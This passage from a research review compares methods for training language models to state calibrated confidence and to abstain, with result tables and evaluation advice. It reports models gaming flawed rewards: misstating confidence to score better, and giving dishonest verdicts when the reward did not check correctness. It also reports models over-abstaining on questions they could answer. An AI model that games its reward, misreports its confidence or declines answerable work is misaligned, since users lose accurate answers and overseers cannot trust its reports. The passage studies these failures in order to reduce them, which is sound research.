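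DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues assume a proper scoring rule in their proof that confidence settles at the true success rate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are 0.65 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones. Always stating the true rate of 0.30 gives an average error of 0.21, but always stating 0.15 lowers it to 0.15. The reward therefore encourages the model to understate its confidence on this question and overstate it on questions it usually gets right. Replacing absolute error with squared error would fix this.

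### Confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, the model states two numbers, one for how sound its reasoning is ($c_r$) and one for how likely its answer is to be right ($c_a$). Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- For a right answer, the penalty is 0.4 × ($c_a$ − $c_r$)², which discourages high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts.
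- For a wrong answer, it is 0.15 × $c_r$², which discourages confidence in the reasoning that led there.

A wrong answer with $c_a$ = 0.2 and $c_r$ = 0.9 receives a reward of −0.04 under RLCR and −0.16 under RL-ARC. No verifier checks the reasoning during training, so only the prompt and the correctness of the answer determine what $c_r$ means.

The extra terms make slight underconfidence the best policy. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model has no further clues, the expected reward is highest at $c_a$ = 0.47. At a 70% chance, it is highest at 0.67.

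Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others.

| Model and reward | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
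| Qwen3-8B, correctness | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B, correctness | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison and recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR lost, most clearly with Llama. Its ranking of answers improved much less, except with Qwen3-8B.

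Two tests with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that part of the calibration gain comes simply from lower confidence. On the six non-mathematics benchmarks, training with only the penalty on wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, while training with only the penalty on right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. Lee and Lee also shuffled the trained model's confidences among its answers. On mathematics, this raised ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on which answer gets which confidence. On the other benchmarks, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19, and most of the gain disappeared.

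### The starting success rate

A model also needs to be right often enough when online training begins. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports training two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with the ternary reward. Granite-3.3-2B started at 46.8% accuracy and Qwen3-4B at 67.5%. The break-even chance of being right is (1 + *a*)/2.

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Granite abstains after training | Qwen abstains after training |
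|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the break-even chance exceeded its starting accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was above every break-even chance in the table, never collapsed. As with reward hacking, average accuracy seems to determine the outcome when a model can't yet distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

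Training for correctness first can move a model past this point. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the idea on logic puzzles, using a reward given for one of two verdicts without checking whether it was correct. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model directly on this reward, its rate of honest verdicts on puzzles where the rewarded verdict was wrong fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47%. When they first trained the same model with a reward given only for verified work, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. For abstention, the equivalent is to start with a low abstention reward and raise it as accuracy improves.

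Correctness training also makes a model more overconfident, and Damani and colleagues suspected that it leaves a poor starting point for learning confidence. CalibSFT may improve that starting point. Wang and colleagues applied Rewarding Doubt to a correctness-trained model, and when they used CalibSFT between the two stages, the result had the highest mathematics AUROC of the five methods.

### Offline labels before online rewards

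CalibSFT's success rates are offline labels, so they can go out of date. This matters less when they only set the starting point for reinforcement learning, because the later rewards come from fresh checks. The two stages also have different strengths. CalibSFT alone cut ECE on the general benchmarks from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above 0.7 with four of the five methods.

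The evidence for abstention is weaker. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where the original model abstained on only 0.03% of questions even though the prompt invited it to. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight contains an abstention. They tried online training alone and after two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions, and the other used it for the questions the model had answered wrongly.

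| Preparation | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 46% |
| None, online training only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Random "I don't know" | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| "I don't know" where the model was wrong | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

Online training alone never taught the model to abstain, as the *h*(1 − *h*) rule predicts. Both kinds of preparation did, but they badly hurt its performance, and labels based on the model's own errors did worse than random ones. Jha and colleagues blame the roughly 60% abstention rate those labels produced, from which the model couldn't recover. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model also became less accurate on the questions it did attempt. Fine-tuning may have damaged its ability to solve problems, as it did in Wei and colleagues'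 tests on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the test set had only about 100 questions and the online-only run used an abstention reward of −0.25 instead of −0.5.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) also applies supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before GRPO. Its labels mark whether a question is answerable, not whether the model knows the answer.

A limited search found no experiment that uses answer-or-abstain DPO as a first stage before online rewards. The combination is plausible, because a developer can write "I don't know" into the pairs even if the model never produces it. But DPO can make the preferred reply less likely, or train the model to always abstain on some questions and never on others. Either outcome would leave few groups with both answers and abstentions. Supervised fine-tuning that includes the model's own reasoning is better tested as a first stage.

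After any first stage, a developer can check the model with little compute by sampling eight replies to each of a few hundred questions. For abstention, the useful measure is the share of groups that contain both an attempt and an abstention. If the model abstained 10% of the time on every question, 57% of groups would contain at least one abstention. For stated confidence, the useful measure is the number of different values per group, which on average stayed below 5.3 in Wang and colleagues' unprepared runs and roughly doubled with CalibSFT. Retesting the model with abstaining forbidden, as described earlier, shows whether it has lost accuracy.

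## Testing when the trained model abstains

In an invented example, two trained models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 and gets 80% of those right, while Model B answers 40 and gets 85% of those right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 12 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Model B | 34 | 6 | 60 | 28 | 10 |

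A leads by 36 to 28 with a penalty of one point per error, but B leads by 10 to 0 with a penalty of four. The two tie at a penalty of about 2.3 points. A gives 14 more right answers than B and 6 more wrong ones, so its 20 extra answers are in effect 70% right. They help only a user whose break-even point is below 70%.

Neither score shows which model is better at choosing the questions to decline, because A may simply be more willing to answer. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the problem easy to see. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention earns nothing. The average score is then

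$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy of the answers given} - t)$$

where coverage is the share of questions the model answers. A model whose answers are more accurate than *t* can raise this score just by answering more.

### Comparison at equal coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by comparing methods at the same coverage. In the example, the developer would rank A's 60 answers by confidence, withhold the 20 least confident and compare the other 40 with B's. If 36 of A's 40 are right, A beats B at any penalty. If only 32 are right, B does better at that coverage.

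The ranking can use stated confidence or the agreement among several sampled answers. A poor confidence estimate will make A look worse than it is, so the result applies to the model and the estimate together. Random withholding is a useful baseline. Dropping 20 of A's answers at random would cut its errors from 12 to about 8 but leave its accuracy at 80%.

Fewer errors at equal coverage can still have two causes. The model may answer better than it did before training, or it may be better at declining. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by checking what the original model answered to each question:

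$$\text{errors after} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}) - \text{errors withheld}$$

Suppose the original model answered all 100 questions and got 50 wrong. Model B corrects 7 of those errors, gets 3 previously correct answers wrong, and abstains on 60 questions, 40 of which the original got wrong. It therefore makes 50 − 7 + 3 − 40 = 6 errors. Of its abstentions, 67% fall on questions the original got wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random abstention. The error rate alone doesn't show that a net 4 of the 44 errors eliminated came from better answers rather than abstention.

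Close comparisons need large test sets. With 500 questions, B would answer 200, and the 95% margin of error on its 85% accuracy would be about five percentage points, as large as its lead over A. Around 2,000 questions would be safer.

### Four tests and one grading decision

The developer should run the original and the trained model through the same four tests, whichever method did the training.

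| Test | Questions and prompt | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | Questions the original model got right every time | The share the trained model declines |
| Unseen subjects | Subjects absent from the training data | Right, wrong and declined, for each subject |
| Changed wording | The same questions with a request for brevity, an offered "I don't know" or an insistent user | The questions on which the decision changes |
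| Changed penalty | The same questions with several stated penalties | Any question declined at a low penalty but answered at a higher one |

Evaluators must first decide what counts as an abstention, and their choice can change the result. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) graded replies from open models with both a language-model grader and a rule that checked the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%.

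Replies that deny a question's premise can also be mistaken for abstentions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about features added to the game Minecraft after the cut-off of the documents supplied to them. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and so it would give 0 points. The item does exist, and the model had no grounds for ruling it out. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention. Under that rule, and without retrieved documents, switching on step-by-step thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models. Counting denials as abstentions changed this result.

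### Questions the model can answer

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) splits its test questions by whether the model answered them correctly before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model should still answer correctly the questions it got right before, and decline the ones it got wrong. The split directly measures over-abstention, but labels based on a single answer are noisy. The test is more reliable if it uses only questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten, since very few abstentions on those can be justified.

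Ready-made benchmarks don't replace this step. AbstentionBench labels questions as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark has no category for questions that have an answer the model can't work out, such as very hard mathematics problems. A model gets no credit for rightly declining to answer them.

### Unseen subjects

In the GSM8K test described earlier, the model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the problems, while their online model abstained on 2.7%. This is weak evidence against fixed preference pairs, because the first model learned by supervised fine-tuning and the comparison includes no DPO model.

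The test is also a better measure of needless abstention than of useful abstention, because the model could solve most of the problems. The online model still answered 12.7% incorrectly. It abstained on about 18% of the problems it did not get right, compared with 55% on CRAG with web pages supplied. Abstaining did little harm on mathematics, but it also prevented few errors. Calculation errors may be harder for a model to detect than missing facts.

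Other results are mixed. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time-dependent facts and tested them on other kinds of questions. Abstention learned through supervised fine-tuning carried over in part, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. By contrast, the online training in *Abstain-R1* improved refusals on a dataset not used in either training stage, and accuracy on that dataset's answerable questions stayed about the same.

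Supervised labels can also transfer better than the GSM8K result suggests. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each fine-tuning example by how well the model knows the answer. On SelfAware, a dataset outside its training domain, the precision of the model's "I don't know" replies was 87.5% with the best weighting, compared with 74.7% for the ordinary fixed-label method. Developers can't reliably predict transfer from the training method alone, so they need to test the model on each subject it will be used for.

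### Changed wording

Offering a model an "unknown" option can itself cause it to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each with a set of premises and a conclusion to judge true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third choice. Every question had a true-or-false answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

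When Ling and colleagues replaced the answer option "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. In one reply, a model described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that the abstention was a bias, not an inability. That conclusion is too strong. Guessing gets 50% on a true-or-false question, so a model would score 66% if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Whether those abstentions were mistakes also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 66% chance of being right, answering is better than abstaining at a penalty of one but worse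 at a penalty of three.

The logic questions add a further complication because "Unknown" is a genuine answer in both datasets, meaning that the premises don't settle the matter. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their replies attributed this to the question at least 94.6% of the time and hardly ever to their own ability. In many of these cases, the model may therefore have failed to find a proof and reported that none exists. Either way, a developer can run the test with and without the option and treat the difference as an effect of the prompt.

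Ling and colleagues found that the larger instruction-tuned Gemma models they tested abstained less when offered the option. Size may reduce the effect, but a small model trained to abstain especially needs the check.

The tone of a conversation also affects how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5 when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points for Gemma. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request, rather than the pressure, may have caused the increase. Tests of wording should change one thing at a time where possible.

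### Changed penalties

A model that follows a stated scoring rule should answer fewer questions as the penalty for errors rises. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints from three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main test used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold *t*. It also listed the scores, which were 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

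Two checks don't require knowing the model's actual confidence. As the threshold rises, coverage (the share of questions answered) must not increase, and the model must not answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Both checks assume that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's confidence. The models often failed these checks. On a subset of 500 questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points on average. In the final OLMo 3 model, 40% of decisions across five thresholds were in an order that the second check rules out.

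The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect:

| Prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| Rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| The same rule, after a request for a short reply | 9% |
| The rule as point penalties (lose 3, gain 1) | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule, plus an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

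With the instruction in the last row, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Someone who tested that prompt only at a 75% threshold would see the model abstain often and might conclude that it was following the rule. Abstention had little room to rise in this model, but it also hardly rose in four other open models that started with abstention rates between 38% and 66%.

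Such results could occur if the models can apply the rule but misjudge how likely they are to be right. Moon therefore told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires, the models averaged 0.037. The scale penalizes gradual shifts, and some models gave their own estimate as much weight as the number in the prompt. Still, most of these models seem unable to apply a threshold to their own answers even when given the probability. The larger commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough.

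*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar failure with stated penalties. The models rarely abstained however high the penalty, so their scores became strongly negative. Their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. The paper therefore proposes applying the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards, as Wu and colleagues did.

### From supervised fine-tuning to the final model

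Moon's checkpoints also show how ordinary post-training affects these behaviors. Each cell below gives the result after supervised fine-tuning, then after preference training, then for the released model. The rule had a 75% threshold, and the score is 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Overconfidence is the average probability the model gives its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy.

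| Model | Abstention | Score per question | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% → 70% → 70% | −0.79 → −0.28 → −0.23 | 0.18 → 0.26 → 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% → 3% → 5% | −0.92 → −0.80 → −0.80 | 0.10 → 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% → 6% → 5% | −0.58 → −0.42 → −0.48 | 0.19 → 0.25 → 0.27 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% → 12% → 10% | −1.08 → −0.94 → −0.88 | 0.16 → 0.25 → 0.23 |

The preference stage used DPO in the first three models and a related method, APO, in SmolLM3. It improved the score in all four, but every checkpoint still scored below 0, which is what a model that always abstains would score. The last stage was further reinforcement learning in the first three models and a merge of models in SmolLM3. Its effects were smaller and less consistent.

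Preference training raised overconfidence by 0.093 on average and barely changed accuracy. It mostly pushed the probabilities toward the extremes and left their ranking nearly intact, so temperature scaling removed most of the added calibration error. OLMo 3 also became less consistent as its score improved. The share of its decisions in an impossible order rose from 30% after supervised fine-tuning to 37% after DPO and 40% in the final model.

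These were general preference pairs, not pairs that compare answering with abstaining, so the table describes the models a developer is likely to start from and doesn't measure the effect of using DPO to teach abstention. The stages also differ in both data and method, so it is hard to attribute any change to DPO itself.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon then fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 model to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt. One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and a later one with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows the share of test questions each version answered.

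| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

The first version answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this, though Moon also used 50% more examples for that version and trained it only once. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, neither version scored higher than always abstaining. This failure didn't occur on every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two-threshold recipe scored +0.088 at 75%, compared with −0.054 for the untrained model.

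Both versions then failed the wording test. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to about 94% in the first version and from 5% to 93% in the second. A developer who tested only the training prompt would have released a model that stops abstaining whenever a user asks for a short answer. Moon used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have run the same check, which takes one extra line in the prompt, on models trained with answer-or-abstain DPO or a ternary reward.

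Changing the penalty in the training reward has a clearer effect than changing it in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate models with different penalties on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right 40.6% of the time and wrong 48.4%. With a penalty of one, it was wrong 7.8% of the time and abstained 70.3%. With a penalty of five, it always abstained. A 40.6% chance of being right is below the break-even point for both penalties, so abstaining was the better policy. These figures come from a single puzzle, picked to illustrate the change. The approach also needs a separate training run for each penalty.

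A threshold outside the model avoids those extra runs, but it must also pass the test on unseen subjects. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used graded answers to convert the probability of "true" into a calibrated confidence, and gave only the answers above the threshold. When the graded answers came from the same datasets as the test questions, this method answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, it answered 29% at the 75% threshold and scored worse than abstaining on every question. With a conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious. Only the cut-off had moved, so refitting the conversion on graded questions from the new subject should be enough, as with temperature scaling.

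## What direct comparisons report

Several groups have trained the same model with different methods and compared the results. Cheng and colleagues did this for abstention, as did Wei and colleagues. For confidence, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) changes how PPO rewards confidence, then applies the same idea to DPO. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses both DPO and GRPO to train models to state a confidence after each sentence of a long answer.

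| Experiment | Methods | Models | Training data | Labels | Online reward | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | DPO, PPO | Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | Known if 10 of 10 answers are right | Reward model trained on fixed pairs | Truthful rate |
| Wei and colleagues | DPO, repeated DPO, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG with web pages | For DPO, known if 1 of 256 answers is right | Ternary | Truthfulness score |
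| Xie and colleagues | Supervised, DPO, GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Seven tasks | Reference answers | Right or wrong | ECE and AUROC of token probabilities |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Supervised, GRPO | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | CommonsenseQA, OpenAI Moderation | Reference answers | Right or wrong | ECE of token probabilities |
| Leng and colleagues | PPO and DPO variants | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | General prompts | Ranked replies with random confidences attached | Reward model | ECE and AUROC of stated confidence |
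| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, GRPO | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Questions with long answers | Fact-check scores | Logarithmic | Calibration of stated confidence |

In each of these experiments, the offline and online runs differ in their labels, rewards or tuning as well as in the age of the replies. These other differences often explain part of the result.

### DPO and PPO on answer-or-abstain pairs

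Cheng and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and also tested on Natural Questions and ALCUNA. The 8,857 ALCUNA questions are about invented entities, so the model can't know the answers and should always abstain. "Best of ten" in the table means sampling ten replies from the warmed-up model and keeping the one that PPO's reward model scores highest.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | Correct abstentions | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: right | Correct abstentions | Truthful rate | ALCUNA: abstained |
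|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% | 91.7% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 98.1% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% | 92.7% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 20.6% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 98.3% |

DPO scored 1.4 points higher than PPO on TriviaQA and 1.3 points higher on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions gap could easily be due to chance, since that test has only 3,610 questions. Neither method was consistently more cautious. PPO gave fewer right answers than DPO on TriviaQA but more on Natural Questions.

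The difference is clearer on ALCUNA, where PPO failed to abstain on 7.3% of the questions and DPO on 1.9%. Part of this gap may come from the grading. The DPO model sometimes reworded its refusal on these questions, so Cheng and colleagues counted any reply containing one key phrase from the refusal sentence as a refusal. If the PPO model sometimes reworded that phrase, this method would have counted some of its refusals as answers.

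PPO's reward model learned from fixed pairs, so the experiment tests training on new replies without new labels. When the same reward model was used to choose the best of ten replies from the model before PPO training, the truthful rate was higher than PPO's on both question sets. This suggests that the reward model wasn't the main problem, and PPO's shortfall seems to have come from how it optimized the scores. However, best of ten has the advantage of generating ten replies to every test question.

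DPO's lead also depends on the small supervised term in its loss. Without that term, DPO's truthful rate on TriviaQA was 66.1%, about 10 points below PPO's.

### DPO and GRPO on factual questions

Wei and colleagues found a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG and tested it on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. The model received documents with every question. For repeated DPO, they started from the DPO model and built new pairs before each round.

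The table gives averages over the four sets. The shares of right answers and abstentions for the DPO runs come from adding and subtracting the reported scores. RLKF, or reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, is an earlier method for training models to refuse questions they can't answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempts | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
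| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% | −16.4 |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | 45% | −10.1 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | 48% | −4.4 |
| Round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | 50% | −0.1 |
| Round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 58% | 12.6 |
| Round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | 49% | −2.0 |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 51% | 1.6 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% | 25.6 |

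GRPO and the third DPO round gave nearly identical shares of right answers. GRPO's 13-point lead over that round comes from abstaining on questions that the DPO model answered wrongly. Since GRPO had no fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, it would rank higher under any penalty for errors. Its ranking therefore doesn't depend on the choice of truthfulness score, even though its reward uses the same three values as that score.

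GRPO also led on every question set. Its lead over DPO's third round was 9 points on CRAG, the training set, and 11 to 18 points on the others. The comparison slightly favors DPO because it uses DPO's best round, and a developer would need a validation set to know to stop there.

Wei and colleagues tested RLKF on a second model and without documents as well:

| Model and setting | RLKF: right | Wrong | Score | GRPO: right | Wrong | Score |
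|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.0% | 35.4% | 1.6 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 24.9% | 34.7% | −9.8 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 31.3% | 18.7% | 12.6 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 16.5% | 39.1% | −22.6 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 5.7 |

RLKF gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones in all four settings. Because RLKF is a reinforcement learning method, the choice of reinforcement learning over preference pairs can't alone explain these gaps. The cause is hard to identify because the paper describes the pairs for DPO and the settings for GRPO in detail, but not its version of RLKF.

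### Whether online training explains the gap

Wei and colleagues attribute DPO's weak result to its fixed dataset, which keeps the model from adjusting its behavior as it learns. They think repeated DPO helps for a while but can't balance trying new replies against reinforcing old ones, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns continually from its own replies.

The first three DPO rounds support part of this explanation. New pairs raised the score by almost 23 points, with the same algorithm and recipe for making pairs. Each round also adds training, but that is probably not the main reason for the gain. The researchers tried one, two and three passes over the data and chose one for DPO, so extra passes over the original pairs apparently didn't help much.

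Their results with other rewards suggest that online training alone is not enough. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward scored 4.5 on the same four sets, about 8 points below the third DPO round. When they added fixed labels to that reward, the score rose to 11.7, still slightly below DPO's best. The choice of reward therefore matters at least as much as whether the replies come from the current model.

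The two methods also had different targets. The 256-sample rule counts a question as known if even one sampled answer is right, so DPO trains the model to answer many questions on which the ternary reward favors abstaining. Given these labels, DPO's low abstention rate is expected.

Changes in the pairs between rounds might explain why abstention rose suddenly in round 3 and fell in round 4, though this is speculation based on the labeling rule. If the researchers relabeled the questions for each round, the model would make fewer attempts at questions on which it had started to abstain, and so would get fewer lucky right answers. More questions would then count as unknown, and the next round would teach more abstention. But once the model abstained every time on a question, there would be no wrong answer to reject, and the question would drop out of the pairs. The remaining pairs would mostly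 reward answering. Counts of known and unknown pairs in each round would test this idea, but the paper doesn't give them.

Tuning is another possible cause. Wei and colleagues did tune DPO, searching over batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of passes. But they chose a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, six times that of Cheng and colleagues, and they don't describe a supervised warm-up or a supervised term in the loss. Cheng and colleagues needed the supervised term to get their DPO model to write the refusal reliably at their strictest threshold. Wei and colleagues also don't report how much compute each method used.

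GRPO's lead over DPO probably depends on the model as well. GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 42 points over prompting, but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 8, from 22.1 to 29.9. Wei and colleagues didn't report DPO results for the larger model, but GRPO's lead there could not have exceeded 8 points unless DPO scored lower than prompting alone.

The ternary reward with GRPO performs best in this paper, but its 36-point lead over DPO does not measure how much online training adds. A fairer baseline would be DPO with a 50% threshold, a supervised term, and preference pairs that also reject abstention on questions the model can answer.

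### Token probabilities after three kinds of training

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, each for 1,600 steps on data from the same seven tasks. They measured confidence from token probabilities rather than asking the model to state it, and no reward depended on a stated confidence.

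On four tasks the model chooses from a list of labels, and its confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all permitted labels. On the other three it writes an answer, and a second prompt asks whether that answer is correct. The confidence is then

$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. In AG News, it identifies the topic of an article, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the best ending to a text.

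| Task | ECE: before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO | AUROC: before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.817 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| AG News | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.750 | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
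| GSM8K | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.158 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.886 | 0.850 |
| Average | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

Average accuracy was 78.2% before training, 82.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 80.6% after GRPO and 81.3% after DPO.

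Supervised fine-tuning had by far the best results on both calibration measures. Average ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO, while AUROC hardly changed under GRPO and fell noticeably under DPO. The claim in the paper's abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is therefore too strong.

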